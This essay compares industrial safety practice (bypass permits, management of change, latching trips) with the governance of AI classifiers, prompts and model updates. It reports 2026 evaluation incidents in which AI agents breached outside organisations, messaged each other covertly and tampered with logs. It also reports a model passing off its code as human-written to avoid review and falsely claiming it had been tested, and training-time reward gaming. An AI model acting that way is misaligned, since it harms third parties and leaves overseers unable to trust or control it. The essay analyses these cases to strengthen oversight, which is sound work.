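Developers switch off classifiers when testing what a model can do, because blocking a task would hide whether the model could complete it. In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) each disclosed that agents in such tests had acted against real people or organisations. The dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) and AISI's *Incident Report*.

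| Tester | Safeguards off or missing | Start of harmful activity | Discovery | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Classifiers and monitoring of models' reasoning off; agents broke through the isolation | 11 July (breach of Hugging Face) | 20 July | 9 days |
| Anthropic | Classifiers and monitoring off; internet access open by mistake | April | 24 July | About 3 months |
| AISI | Developers' cyber classifiers off; internet access open on purpose | 25 July | 28 July | 3 days |

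The nine days understate OpenAI's delay, because its staff had seen signs of trouble much earlier. In its technical report, OpenAI says that around 26 May an internal team noticed agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security alert led responders to one of the evaluations, but on-call staff advised them that they didn't need to stop it. The agents' activity then caused an outage on 4 July. OpenAI repaired the affected service and resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July, though those leading the response hadn't grasped how much the agents were communicating. The breach of Hugging Face began four days later. OpenAI linked its agents to the breach 55 days after they first reached the internet through the service.

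OpenAI already had monitors that read models' written reasoning, but it didn't run them on these evaluations. It says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. The current monitors may be better than the ones it had at the time, so this doesn't prove that running the old ones would have been enough.

Anthropic's test machines could reach the internet from the start, although the prompt told the model that they couldn't, because the company and an outside testing firm, Irregular, had misunderstood each other. As on one of the Gulf platforms, staff believed they had a protection that didn't exist. Anthropic had transcripts of the tests, but it didn't find the problem until OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to review them. By the end of July it had reached two affected organisations, and neither had detected the intrusion.

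AISI had deliberately allowed internet access because it considered the risk acceptable with earlier models. It admits it didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough as models became more capable. In ten of 122 test runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions, including an attempt to get malicious code into a public software project. AISI had no monitoring designed for these tests. Its general security monitoring raised the alarm only when data left through a network that hides the origin of internet traffic. Staff then stopped all the runs within an hour.

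The US offshore rule also permits bypasses for testing, but only while somebody watches the bypassed function. None of the three testers had a person or software keeping such watch during the evaluations that went wrong. AISI and OpenAI have since started adding this monitoring. AISI will also require staff to justify internet access for each test instead of allowing it by default, which brings its practice closer to a bypass permit.

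The testers have published a lot about these incidents, but they have largely chosen what to release. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) describes a 37-page report from OpenAI and a 91-page one from two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) say in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that they covered 26 June to 13 July, while Fortune says OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July. Neither period includes late May, when a team at OpenAI first noticed the problem. Late May deserved outside scrutiny, because Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes from OpenAI's own report that the company missed or failed to act on several warnings. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR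 urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants investigators of future incidents to have complete transcripts and the right to interview staff.

A public register also has an entry on the Anthropic cases, OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026). Such registers are unlikely to include an evaluation that runs with its classifiers off and harms nobody. Outsiders therefore know about three sets of tests that went wrong, but not how many ran in the same conditions without incident.

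### Settings chosen by the business that deploys the model

Businesses that provide agents to their staff can change the safeguards for everyone at once. Anthropic lets an administrator set an organisation's default permission mode or turn off the new classifier mode. Garner Health, a customer, made classifier mode the default for all 550 employees. If Anthropic's tests are right, the change made them safer, and an administrator who insists on manual prompts may be choosing the weaker safeguard.

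*PegasusAI Studio* (2026) explains the permission settings for an agent on a scientific computing platform. The agent can read logs and edit files in the user's project folders without asking, but it has to ask before it submits a job or writes anywhere else in the user's home directory. Those other locations include the agent's own configuration, so an agent that could write to them freely might change which actions need approval.

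There is much less public evidence about deployers than about the companies that make the models. A settings file shows which mode is in force now, but not who changed it, when or why, unless the business keeps a history of the file. The administrator knows about the change, but an employee may notice only that the prompts have stopped. Businesses have little reason to publish such settings. Garner Health's choice is public because Anthropic used the company as an example in its announcement.

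### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to be able to record events automatically. Once this requirement applies, businesses that use these systems must keep the logs they control for at least six months. But the Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model or system goes on the market, which is when many evaluations with classifiers turned off take place.

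Laws on reporting AI incidents focus on harm. The EU AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents. California's frontier AI law, signed in September 2025, gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", which it defines mainly in terms of death, injury or catastrophic risk. Neither law, as passed, requires companies to publish a list of the safeguards they have switched off, so a bypass that hurts nobody can stay private.

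### A log entry for a classifier

The entry below is invented. It shows how a developer could apply the industrial procedure to an evaluation that needs a classifier off.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Tag | CYBER-OUT-02 |
| Equipment | Cybersecurity classifier on one unreleased model, in the test cluster only |
| Reason | To measure whether the model can write exploits when nothing blocks it |
| Risk review | The classifier normally stops attacks on real systems; the biology classifier stays on |
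| Compensating measure | No internet access: at 08:40 an engineer tried to reach an outside address from a test machine and failed. A second engineer watches live alerts and can stop every run |
| Authorised by | Duty security manager, who doesn't work on the evaluation |
| Applied | 3 March, 09:00 |
| Time limit | 4 March, 09:00, when the classifier comes back on automatically |
| Display | Red banner on the evaluation team's and security team's screens |
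| Removed | 3 March, 17:20; the classifier then blocked a standard harmful request |
| Supporting documents | List of 400 runs, all transcripts and the network log |
| Audit | 10 March: a reviewer from another team searched the network log for outside connections and found none |

Anthropic had told its model that there was no internet access but had not confirmed this, a problem the check at 08:40 would have addressed. A time limit would have made AISI reconsider a decision it made when models were weaker. For OpenAI, the most useful line names a person who is watching and can stop the runs.

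Software could automatically fill in part of an override entry, including the tag, the equipment and the times. A person still has to supply the reason, the risk review and the authorisation. A company could have an automatic record of every time a classifier was turned off and still not know whether anyone had a good reason for it.

### Records that nobody reads

Software logs can still be far more complete than those on the Gulf platforms. Anthropic could go back over 141,006 test runs and found all three incidents within about a day of starting. Transcripts also show what a model did at each step, which a paper bypass form would not.

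But those transcripts had existed since April. The incidents involved only six runs, or about one in 23,500, so occasional spot checks would probably have missed them. A reviewer who picked 1,000 runs at random would have had about a 4% chance of seeing at least one of the six, and would have needed to read around 55,000 for a 95% chance. Software that searched every run for outside connections would have been much more practical, and Anthropic says that real-time monitoring would have helped it find the problem sooner.

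A log must be complete, and the agents must also be unable to alter it. In an industrial plant, a crew might neglect a bypass form, but the equipment can't tamper with it. Greenblatt (2026) reports that the agents in the OpenAI incident tried to tamper with logs as part of their attempts to cheat on the evaluation.

The evidence that overrides become routine is stronger than the evidence that they go unrecorded. Users routinely override permission prompts and testers routinely switch off classifiers, but computers usually keep some record of both. Often the record gives no reason for the override, or nobody reads it in time. At OpenAI, someone did follow up the alert on 27 June, but the evaluation continued anyway.

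OpenAI now expects responders to its most severe alerts to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. In June, staff could let the run continue because they saw no need to stop it, whereas under the new rule they would need evidence that it was safe to continue.

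## Whether management of change can govern prompts, classifiers and model updates

The fourth prediction is about changes that nobody regards as overrides. Unlike people who switch off a classifier for a test, a company that rewrites a chatbot's system prompt (the standing instructions it receives before a user's first message) to make the chatbot friendlier could weaken a safeguard without noticing. Process plants guard against this with management of change, a formal review that must approve a change to a hazardous process before the change takes effect.

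### What the US rule requires

In the United States, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates workplace safety, made this review compulsory in its *Final Rule on Process Safety Management of Highly Hazardous Chemicals* (1992). The rule, 29 CFR 1910.119, applies to sites with large amounts of dangerous chemicals, such as 10,000 pounds of a flammable gas in one place. Paragraph (l), reproduced in eCFR's *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals*, requires employers to have written procedures for changing chemicals, technology, equipment or operating procedures, and for facility changes that affect the process.

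The only exception is a "replacement in kind", which the rule defines as "a replacement which satisfies the design specification". A crew can replace a worn valve without a review if the new valve meets the same specification. A valve that closes more slowly than the specification allows needs a review, even if it fits the same pipe.

Before any other change, the employer's procedures must address five points:

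1. The technical basis for the change
2. Its effect on safety and health
3. Any modifications to operating procedures
4. How long the change is needed
5. Who has to authorise it

The employer must then inform and train the workers and contractors whose jobs the change affects before the process restarts. It must also update its operating procedures and its process safety information, the file that describes the plant's hazards, safe limits and safety systems. If a modification is significant enough to change that file, the site needs a pre-startup safety review. The reviewers confirm that the equipment matches its design, the procedures are adequate, the training is complete, and the change has met the requirements above. Changing a trip's limit could therefore require a review even if nobody replaced any hardware.

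Temporary changes go through the same process. Under the fourth point, the employer must consider how long a change should last, but paragraph (l) doesn't require anyone to confirm that a temporary change has ended. That step was missing on the Gulf platform that went back into production with its safety devices still bypassed.

Management of change can also apply when no equipment changes. Fisher Phillips, a US law firm, cites a 2009 OSHA memorandum under which staffing changes, reorganisations and budget revisions can require a review. An AI company that halved the team reading flagged conversations would weaken its abuse monitoring without changing any software.

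### Four ordinary changes at an AI company

Some system prompts contain safeguards, so changes to them can warrant this kind of review even when they look minor. Before releasing Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic found that the underlying model had become worse in some respects at handling conversations about suicide and self-harm. The company addressed most of this by changing the system prompt on claude.ai, its chat service, while it worked on a training fix for later models. Someone who later shortened the prompt to save money could remove that protection without knowing its purpose. A plant would list such a safeguard in its process safety information, and an AI company could similarly attach a reason and a test to each protective line of the prompt.

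A new classifier threshold is the easiest change to review. Staff can apply the old and new thresholds to the same scores, and the lower one will block everything the higher one did, plus some other requests. A retrained classifier can miss harmful requests that the old one caught, even if it misses fewer overall. Suppose the old classifier missed 100 of 2,000 harmful test requests and the retrained one misses 60. The old classifier may have caught 30 of those 60. Reviewers therefore need a list of the new misses as well as the total.

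A model update can affect several layers at once. The new model may refuse different requests, and its answers may be more useful to attackers. Anthropic already treats large updates much as an industrial plant would. It publishes a system card with each major release, and its policy requires a new risk analysis if a model is "significantly more capable" than those whose risks it has publicly analysed. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer makes the final judgement on how the model changes the company's risk assessment.

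A new tool or data connection can create a hazard even if the model stays the same. Suppose a company connects an agent that reads confidential files to email. An outsider can now send the agent hidden instructions, and the agent can send the files out. Neither connection alone creates this risk. OSHA's rule treats interconnected vessels as a single process, and a company should likewise review the agent, the files and the mailbox together.

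| Change | Main safety question | Who needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| System-prompt edit | Does any deleted or conflicting line protect users? | Everyone who edits or relies on the prompt |
| Classifier threshold | How many more misses or false positives will there be? | Reviewers, support staff, heavily affected customers |
| Classifier retraining | Which harmful requests will it newly miss? | The same people, and those who run the tests |
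| Model update | Do the old tests and safeguards still suit this model? | Customers who build products on it |
| New tool or data connection | What can the whole system now do? | The owners of the data and the connected accounts |

### Where the rule does not fit

No new model is a replacement in kind, because nobody can write a complete specification for the old one. The replacement-in-kind exception still fits an exact copy of a model on another server, and it nearly fits a return to an earlier version if the prompts, tools and classifiers around that version haven't changed since. Companies will be tempted to count any model that passes the usual tests as a replacement in kind. The tests would then take the place of the specification, and a fault they didn't cover would get through without a review.

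Listing a change's effects in advance is also hard. An engineer who changes a pump can trace the pipes it feeds, but requests to a model don't fall into clearly separate categories. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards*, an essay about a classifier that Anthropic aimed at "frontier LLM development", calls the line between that work and other AI research extremely blurry. Much technical safety research lies near that line, so even the staff who chose the classifier's target could not have listed everyone it would affect.

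The duty to inform people is also too narrow for AI. OSHA's rule covers workers and contractors at the site, but the people most affected by a change to an AI model are often customers who have built products on it. They are like a factory whose supplier changes a chemical but sells it under the same name.

In spring 2026, users of Claude Code found that its work had become worse. *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (Axios, 2026) describes them comparing anecdotes, prompts and test results to find out what had changed. *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic at first implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame, but later admitted that a series of engineering mistakes had caused the decline. These users noticed because their work suffered, but customers would have had much less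 evidence of a change that made the model slightly easier to misuse.

### The GPT-4o update that passed most of its tests

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. OpenAI recognised that this behaviour could endanger people's mental health. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

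OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains the fault. OpenAI trains models partly with reward signals, which are scores that make higher-rated kinds of answer more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and made changes to improve the use of memory and more recent data. Each change looked beneficial when staff tested it separately, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI therefore weakened a safeguard while trying to make the model more helpful, which is close to what the prediction describes.

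In OpenAI's review process, the model did well on the standard tests, and a small group of users liked it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because users had responded well. The company's published principles already discouraged sycophancy, but none of its pre-release tests measured it.

The second review step, which covers the effect on safety, should have caught the fault if staff had applied it to the combined update. OpenAI's tests for blocking a release concentrated on malicious users, but this model could harm people who had no bad intent. A stricter authorisation step might also have helped. OSHA's rule requires employers to resolve the recommendations from a hazard analysis and document how they did so. If OpenAI had treated the testers' unease in the same way, someone would have had to explain it before the release. But the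 right warning is easier to pick out afterwards, and testers may feel uneasy about many updates that turn out to be fine.

Staff saw by Sunday, 27 April that the model was misbehaving, and edited its system prompt that night to limit the harm. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, taking about 24 hours to avoid causing new faults. The prompt was the quickest thing to change, so companies will often edit it in an emergency. A management-of-change procedure has to allow this, perhaps by letting staff make the edit at once and reviewing it the next day.

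OpenAI had expected the update to be subtle and did not actively announce it. Fortune (2025) reports that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have tricked the model into revealing its system prompt, then compared it with the prompt after the rollback. The differences suggested that the prompt might have caused the problem, but OpenAI attributes it to training. Without a proper change notice, people outside the company can investigate only the parts they can see.

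OpenAI has since promised to announce even subtle updates, add tests for sycophancy, and block a release over poor behaviour even when user ratings are good. It concluded that "there's no such thing as a 'small' launch", which in industrial terms means that no model update counts as a replacement in kind.

### Two faulty changes to Grok

On 14 May 2025, Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated posts on the social network X. xAI said that someone had changed Grok's prompt without authorisation and circumvented the company's review of such changes. It promised to publish Grok's prompts, prevent employees from changing them without review, and set up a 24-hour monitoring team.

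xAI already had a procedure, but a person with enough access went around it. The authorisation step would have caught this fault, but only if software had enforced it by refusing to load a prompt without a second person's approval.

In July, Grok praised Hitler and posted antisemitic remarks. xAI blamed an update to the code that supplied Grok's instructions, not the underlying language model. The update was live for 16 hours. The company said outdated code had made Grok prone to echo the posts it was answering, including extremist ones.

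A pre-startup review could have caught this second fault by comparing the instructions Grok received with the approved ones, then testing its replies to extremist posts. Like the changed logic on the Gulf platform, the old code did harm because nobody had removed it before the system went live.

### Fable 5's hidden safeguard

During Fable 5's first two days in June 2026, a safeguard Anthropic designed quietly weakened the model's answers on frontier language model work, such as building training systems or designing AI chips. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists three methods from Anthropic's original description: modifying the prompt; using steering vectors, which are numbers added to a model's internal signals to push its behaviour in some direction; and parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which trains a small part of a model or an add-on to it.

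Anthropic had documented the safeguard in a 319-page system card, where Understanding AI found it on page 13. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) preserves the original text. But Fable 5 users received no notice when the safeguard weakened an answer. Critics also feared that researchers would be unable to test the model properly, because they couldn't tell whether a poor score reflected the model's ability or the safeguard. OSHA's rule requires a plant to document a change and also to inform the people whose work it affects before start-up.

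It is less certain that a review would have stopped Anthropic. The secrecy was part of the design, so reviewers who shared the designers' priorities would probably have approved it. Stopping it would have required a reviewer who represented users and had the authority to object. In a statement to WIRED that Willison reproduces, Anthropic later said it had "made the wrong tradeoff".

Anthropic documented the reversal well. On 11 June it added a changelog to the system card, listing each passage it had changed because flagged requests now fell back visibly to another model. The list includes the removal of a footnote about how the earlier safeguard affected the model's alignment. Readers could see that the safeguard had changed and which parts of the assessment the change affected.

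Suspicion continued after the safeguard ended. *One AI Company’s ‘Overcaution’ Seems to Be Many Users’ ‘Sabotage’* (Pearl, 2026) reports that in late November a software developer, Pietro Schirano, accused Claude models of sabotaging machine-learning research. He had built a tool to send such work to other companies' models. An Anthropic spokesperson, Edwin Wee Arbus, replied that the company doesn't degrade answers about AI research "at serving time", meaning while the model is in use. However, he said it had limited some of Fable 5.2's AI research skills during training, such as "kernel work", which usually means writing the low-level code that runs calculations on AI chips.

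A limit introduced in training is harder to disclose than a classifier. When a classifier blocks a request, the software can display a notice to the user. A model that never learned a skill well gives a worse answer, and neither the user nor the software can identify when a safeguard acted. The provider therefore has to describe the limit in its release documents, or users must guess whether they are seeing a mistake, excessive caution or a deliberate restriction.

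### Faults that users notice and faults they don't

The GPT-4o and Grok incidents support the first half of the prediction, because people weakened safeguards while changing something else. They don't support the second half, because the public noticed within days or hours. But both faults showed up in ordinary conversations. If an update made a model more willing to explain how to produce a nerve agent, hardly anyone would ask a question that revealed the change.

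If 100 of 10 million exchanges are harmful and an update cuts a model's refusal rate for harmful requests from 95% to 80%, the model will answer 20 of them instead of five. The 15 extra answers are about one in every 670,000 exchanges, and the people who receive them have no reason to complain. Such a fault would probably never become a public case, so the experiments in which harmless fine-tuning weakened refusals are better evidence than public cases.

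### A change record for a lower threshold

The record below is invented. It concerns a classifier that scores each exchange from 0 to 1 and blocks those at or above a threshold. Lowering the threshold makes the classifier stricter. A company needs to review that change too, because blocking more exchanges can stop legitimate work and overload the staff who handle complaints.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
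| Change | Lower the biology classifier's threshold from 0.80 to 0.70 |
| Type | Not a replacement in kind |
| Reason | Testers found a disguise that gets harmful requests past the classifier; no known use by attackers yet |
| Test set | 2,000 harmful requests, 400 of them disguised in the new way, and 200,000 harmless exchanges; the team that trains the classifier can't see either set |
| Expected change in misses | From 100 to 60 of 2,000 (5% to 3%); among the disguised requests, from 70 to 35 of 400 |
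| Expected change in false positives | From 100 to 240 of 200,000 (0.05% to 0.12%); among biology researchers, from 1.2% to 3% |
| Procedures affected | Support staff receive new guidance; verified laboratories receive a faster route for appeals |
| Approver | Head of safeguards, after written comments from a biologist and the support manager |
| People told | Support staff and verified laboratories on 11 March; a public note that the filter is stricter, without the number |
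| Staged release | 1% of accounts on 12 March, 10% on 13 March, all on 14 March |
| Rollback trigger | More than 0.16% of all exchanges blocked, or more than 4% among biology researchers; the duty safety manager decides within an hour |
| Expiry | 13 April; the threshold stays at 0.70 until the approver reviews it |
| Documents updated | Threshold register, test results, customer release notes |
| Close-out | On 21 March, someone outside the team confirms that the live threshold is 0.70 everywhere and compares the results with the forecast |

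The approver can use the expected figures to weigh fewer misses against more false positives. With 10 million exchanges a day, of which 100 are harmful, false positives would rise from about 5,000 to 12,000. Misses would fall from five to three, if real attacks resemble the test set. The company would block 7,000 more harmless exchanges each day to stop two more harmful ones. That could be worthwhile if either of those two could help someone make a biological weapon, but it would be hard to justify if the classifier only guarded against rude jokes.

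When a temporary change expires, the safer setting should apply. If the company had loosened the filter, the old threshold should return automatically unless someone renewed the change. Here the company has tightened it, so automatic reversal would reduce protection on a date that an attacker might learn. Instead, someone must consider on the expiry date whether a retrained classifier could now stop the disguise with fewer false positives.

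The staged release can test the company's forecast for harmless exchanges, but not for harmful ones. On the first day, 1% of accounts produce about 100,000 exchanges, and the classifier is expected to block about 120 harmless ones. If that forecast is right, more than 160 such blocks would be very unlikely, so the company would soon know if it had underestimated false positives. But those accounts would send only about one harmful request that day, which is too few to show how often the classifier misses them.

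This matters more when a company loosens a filter. If it moved the threshold back from 0.70 to 0.80, the same 1% of accounts would produce only one extra missed request every 50 days. Staff would see 70 fewer false positives on the first day and no sign of harm. A staged release would make almost any loosening look like a success, so the record also needs a test set of harmful requests.

### Too slow, or just paperwork

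Software companies can change a prompt many times a day, and few would accept a review designed for refineries. If a company made 50 changes a day and a full review took four hours of staff time, the reviews would take 200 hours a day, or the full-time work of 25 people. Staff would soon look for ways around the review, as people do with other safeguards that hold up their work.

The usual answer is to match the review to the risk. HSE Blog, a workplace-safety website unconnected with the British regulator, recommends different levels of authorisation for different risks. If automated tests were enough for 45 of the 50 changes, four needed half an hour from one reviewer, and one needed the full four hours, review would take six hours in total. The largest changes also happen less often than the objection implies. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in its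 first year or so, about one every ten weeks.

Tiered review works only if each change goes into the right tier. The person who wants a change has a reason to call it minor, so someone else should set the criteria for each tier. Any edit to a classifier, an agent's permissions or a protective line in a prompt could go automatically to a human reviewer, however small the edit.

Paperwork is the more serious danger, because formal approval doesn't mean anyone has thought about the change. OpenAI followed a substantial process and still released the wrong model. A reviewer who approves dozens of routine changes a day may start behaving like the Claude Code users who approved nearly all of the agent's permission prompts. A company can test for this by occasionally submitting a change with a planted fault and recording whether reviewers find it. It could also count how often a review leads to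 a change being altered or rejected, since a process that never does either is probably a formality.

Reviewers must also know who made a change and whether anyone tested it. Anthropic observed that Mythos 5 once tried to pass off its own code as a human's to avoid a second review, and in another case claimed to have tested its work end to end when it had not. When agents write much of the software, the change form should take the author's identity and the test results directly from systems where the agent can't alter them.

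### Lighter methods that software teams already use

Regression tests repeat a fixed set of checks after every change and compare the results with earlier ones. They take little staff time, so a company can run them after even a small prompt edit. They address the second point in OSHA's rule, but only for faults that someone has thought to test for. Before April 2025, OpenAI had no test for sycophancy, so its existing tests could not have caught the problem however often staff ran them. Once OpenAI had added one, the same fault would have been much harder to repeat.

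A staged release exposes a small share of users to a change first. It can reveal faults that nobody predicted, as long as they are common and visible. Applying July's faulty Grok code to only 1% of replies would probably have exposed the problem with far fewer offensive posts. Staged release works less well for urgent fixes. If attackers are already using a jailbreak, fixing it for 1% of accounts leaves the other 99% vulnerable, and an attacker with several accounts can look for one that still has the old filter.

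Version pinning lets a customer keep using a specific version of a model until they choose to switch. It gives some control back to the people OSHA's rule leaves out. A hospital could test a new version on its own cases, train its staff and then switch, much as a plant prepares for a start-up. But waiting would also delay any safety improvements in the new version, and the provider will eventually withdraw the old one.

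A pinned model can also behave differently if the provider changes the classifiers or hidden instructions around it. Providers could give each combination of model, prompt and filters its own version number and return that number with every answer. Customers could then rerun their tests whenever the number changed. If a new attack required a filter change within hours, the provider could still make it immediately and send customers the new number with a brief notice.

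## Automatic shutdown and the pressure to restart

The fifth prediction is that pressure to restart will shorten shutdowns. Plant engineers have long expected this pressure, so they design an automatic shutdown, or trip, to stop the process even if parts of the trip fail, and to keep it stopped until someone deliberately resets the trip.

### Why a trip stays tripped

The shut-off valve in Goteti's example needs electric power to stay open. If a cable breaks, the valve closes just as it would if the pressure were too high. Engineers accept some spurious trips so that this kind of fault stops the process instead of leaving it unprotected.

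A trip usually also latches, meaning it stays tripped after the reading returns to normal. Suppose closing a valve brings the pressure down. If the trip then reset itself, the valve would reopen, and the pressure could climb and trip it again, repeatedly. Requiring a person to press the reset gives them a chance to find out why the pressure rose before the valve reopens.

Resetting a trip takes seconds, but diagnosing its cause can take days, and the plant loses output every hour it is shut down. Experience may also seem to favour a quick reset. Suppose nine of a trip's last ten activations were spurious. A crew that reset it every time without investigating would have avoided hours of lost production nine times and restarted a faulty process once.

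In 1983, operators at the Salem nuclear power station in New Jersey restarted a reactor without noticing that its automatic trip had failed. The trip is meant to cut power to the electromagnets that hold the control rods out of the core, so that the rods fall in and stop the chain reaction. The power passes through two circuit breakers, and opening either one cuts it off.

- **22 February:** During start-up, low water in a steam generator produced an automatic trip signal. An operator tripped the reactor by hand at almost the same moment, and it shut down normally. The crew then restarted it.
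- **25 February:** Another automatic signal came during start-up, and neither breaker opened. An operator tripped the reactor by hand about 30 seconds later.
- **The investigation:** The same breakers had also failed to respond to the automatic signal on 22 February. A part meant to open them when its voltage dropped was sticking.
- **8 July:** The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, in its Generic Letter 83-28, told nuclear operators to set up a formal review after every unplanned shutdown.

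The failed safeguard went unnoticed on 22 February because the event ended safely. The commission wanted operators to define in advance what would make a restart acceptable, who would decide, which records to check, and when an event needed an independent assessment. Its findings concerned maintenance and review more than any order to hurry, so Salem shows what operators can miss when they restart without a diagnosis, but not how strong the pressure to restart was.

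OpenAI made a similar mistake in July 2026, when it repaired the outage its agents had caused and resumed its cyber evaluations days before the breach of Hugging Face. In its technical report, OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have triggered a response sooner.

### What counts as a safe state for an AI system

In most plants, a closed valve is the safe state because the hazard comes from what flows through it. An AI system can cause harm through an answer, an action or a campaign of misuse, so its safe state depends on what has gone wrong.

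| Action | What stops | What can still go wrong | Who can restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing a request | One answer | Someone with an urgent, legitimate question gets no help | The user, by asking again |
| Falling back to a weaker model | The stronger model's work on the request | The weaker model may mishandle a job it didn't start | The user, by reselecting the stronger model |
| Halting an agent mid-task | The agent's further actions | The work stays half finished | The user or the company running the agent |
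| Suspending an account | Everything that customer runs | Many tasks halt at once, and an attacker may have other accounts | The provider |
| Withdrawing a model | Everyone's use of it | Customers lose a service they rely on, or move to a model with weaker safeguards | The provider, or a government that ordered the withdrawal |

Refusing is most like closing a valve, because a model that only answers questions hasn't yet changed anything outside the conversation. Falling back to a weaker model works when the danger comes from the stronger model's ability, as with exploit writing. It is less suitable for an agent that has started rebuilding a database, since the weaker model may not understand what remains to be done.

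Training has an unusually good safe state, because developers regularly save copies of a model and can return to one. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how the company discarded three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview in February, after the model began to game its rewards. The company resumed from a copy saved before the model had learned to do this. Pausing a training run delays the work and costs money but creates no new hazard, as long as its agents have left nothing running elsewhere.

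Designers also have to decide what happens if the monitor fails. An agent designed like the powered valve could act only while its monitor kept confirming that the monitor was working. If the agent carries on after the monitor crashes, people may not notice that monitoring has stopped.

How quickly a safeguard acts also matters. A classifier that Anthropic built during its summer pause blocks an attempted escape before the action runs. In August, OpenAI said it aimed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting worrying activity. Responders then have another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm, so an agent in a training run could keep working for an hour after the first detection.

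OpenAI's monitoring of its released model, Astra, can stop a task automatically. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that users of ChatGPT or Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, may be asked to review the action before the task continues. When software uses Astra through the API, the task just stops. The approval rates for permission prompts suggest that a user who wants the job finished is a poor judge of whether to restart it. But stopping an API customer's task may leave a change half-finished with nobody watching.

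### An agent stopped halfway through a change

Suppose an agent helps run a waterworks that treats 400 cubic metres of water an hour with 0.8 kilograms of chlorine, a dose of 2 milligrams per litre. Impurities use up 0.7 milligrams per litre, which leaves 1.3 to kill germs in the pipes. The town needs more water, so the agent has to raise the flow to 1,000 cubic metres an hour and the chlorine to 2 kilograms an hour to keep the dose the same.

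The agent raises the flow, but a monitor flags something suspicious and halts the agent before it can change the chlorine dose. The works is now adding 0.8 kilograms of chlorine to every 1,000 cubic metres of water, or 0.8 milligrams per litre, and only 0.1 milligrams per litre remains after the chlorine reacts with impurities. US rules for treated surface water generally require at least 0.2 milligrams per litre where the water enters the town's pipes. The halt has left the town with poorly disinfected water, even if the alarm was false.

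Changing the chlorine first doesn't solve the problem. If the monitor then halted the agent before it raised the flow, the dose would be 5 milligrams per litre, two and a half times what the operators intended. Automatically undoing the change may not be safe either, because the town might have needed the extra water to refill a nearly empty tank.

The agent could alternate between the two settings in ten steps of 10%. If a monitor halted it between any two steps, the dose would be at least 1.8 milligrams per litre. A better solution is to let an ordinary controller keep the chlorine in proportion to the flow, so that the agent changes only one number and a halt can't leave the two settings mismatched. An independent chlorine sensor should still be able to stop unsafe water from leaving the works, and an operator should hear at once that the agent has stopped.

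### AI inside industrial plants

Official guidance also relies on conventional controls when AI fails. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* appeared on 3 December 2025. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the Australian Signals Directorate's cyber security centre wrote it with agencies from the United States and five other countries. Operational technology means the systems that control physical equipment, such as dams and waterworks.

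The agencies' firmest advice is that AI such as large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these systems. They don't rule out machine learning altogether, and note that some modern controllers run small pre-trained models for tasks such as maintaining a known safe state. For any process that uses AI, CISA and its partners recommend:

- a failsafe that returns the process to conventional automation or manual control
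- set thresholds of performance and safety below which the plant stops using the AI
- limits on active control by AI without a person involved
- procedures for bypassing or replacing the AI system, as part of the plant's existing safety plans

Returning to manual control works only if people can still run the plant. The agencies warn that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the skills they need when it fails. Like a valve that sticks between tests, this loss could go unnoticed, so a plant would have to practise running without its AI to check whether staff can still take over.

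A hardwired trip should stay independent of the AI because it protects against the AI's mistakes. Suppose an AI controller makes a dangerous error once in ten years, and the trip fails on one demand in a hundred. If they fail independently, an accident occurs at a rate of 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 per year, or once in 1,000 years. Now suppose the AI can also change the trip's limit, and does so wrongly in one out of every ten of its dangerous errors:

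0.1 × (0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.01) = 0.0109 per year

That is about one accident every 92 years. Making the trip more reliable would hardly help, because most of the remaining risk comes from errors that disable it. An attacker who took over the AI would also gain control of both layers. The agencies similarly prefer designs that send data out of the control network without giving the AI permanent access to it.

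The question is becoming more practical because companies are connecting language models to equipment. Anthropic is testing a Model Hardware Standard that lets agents read and change the settings of laboratory and factory devices. A reference file lists each device's characteristics and the safety limits to be enforced. Anthropic says agents can sometimes recover from hardware errors without human help. This is useful for a laser that has lost its frequency, but it is the opposite of what HSE expects after a trip. Researchers at the biotechnology company Genentech had to explain to Claude that errors caused by foaming samples were physical faults, not software bugs. An agent that makes this mistake may keep restarting a machine that needs repair.

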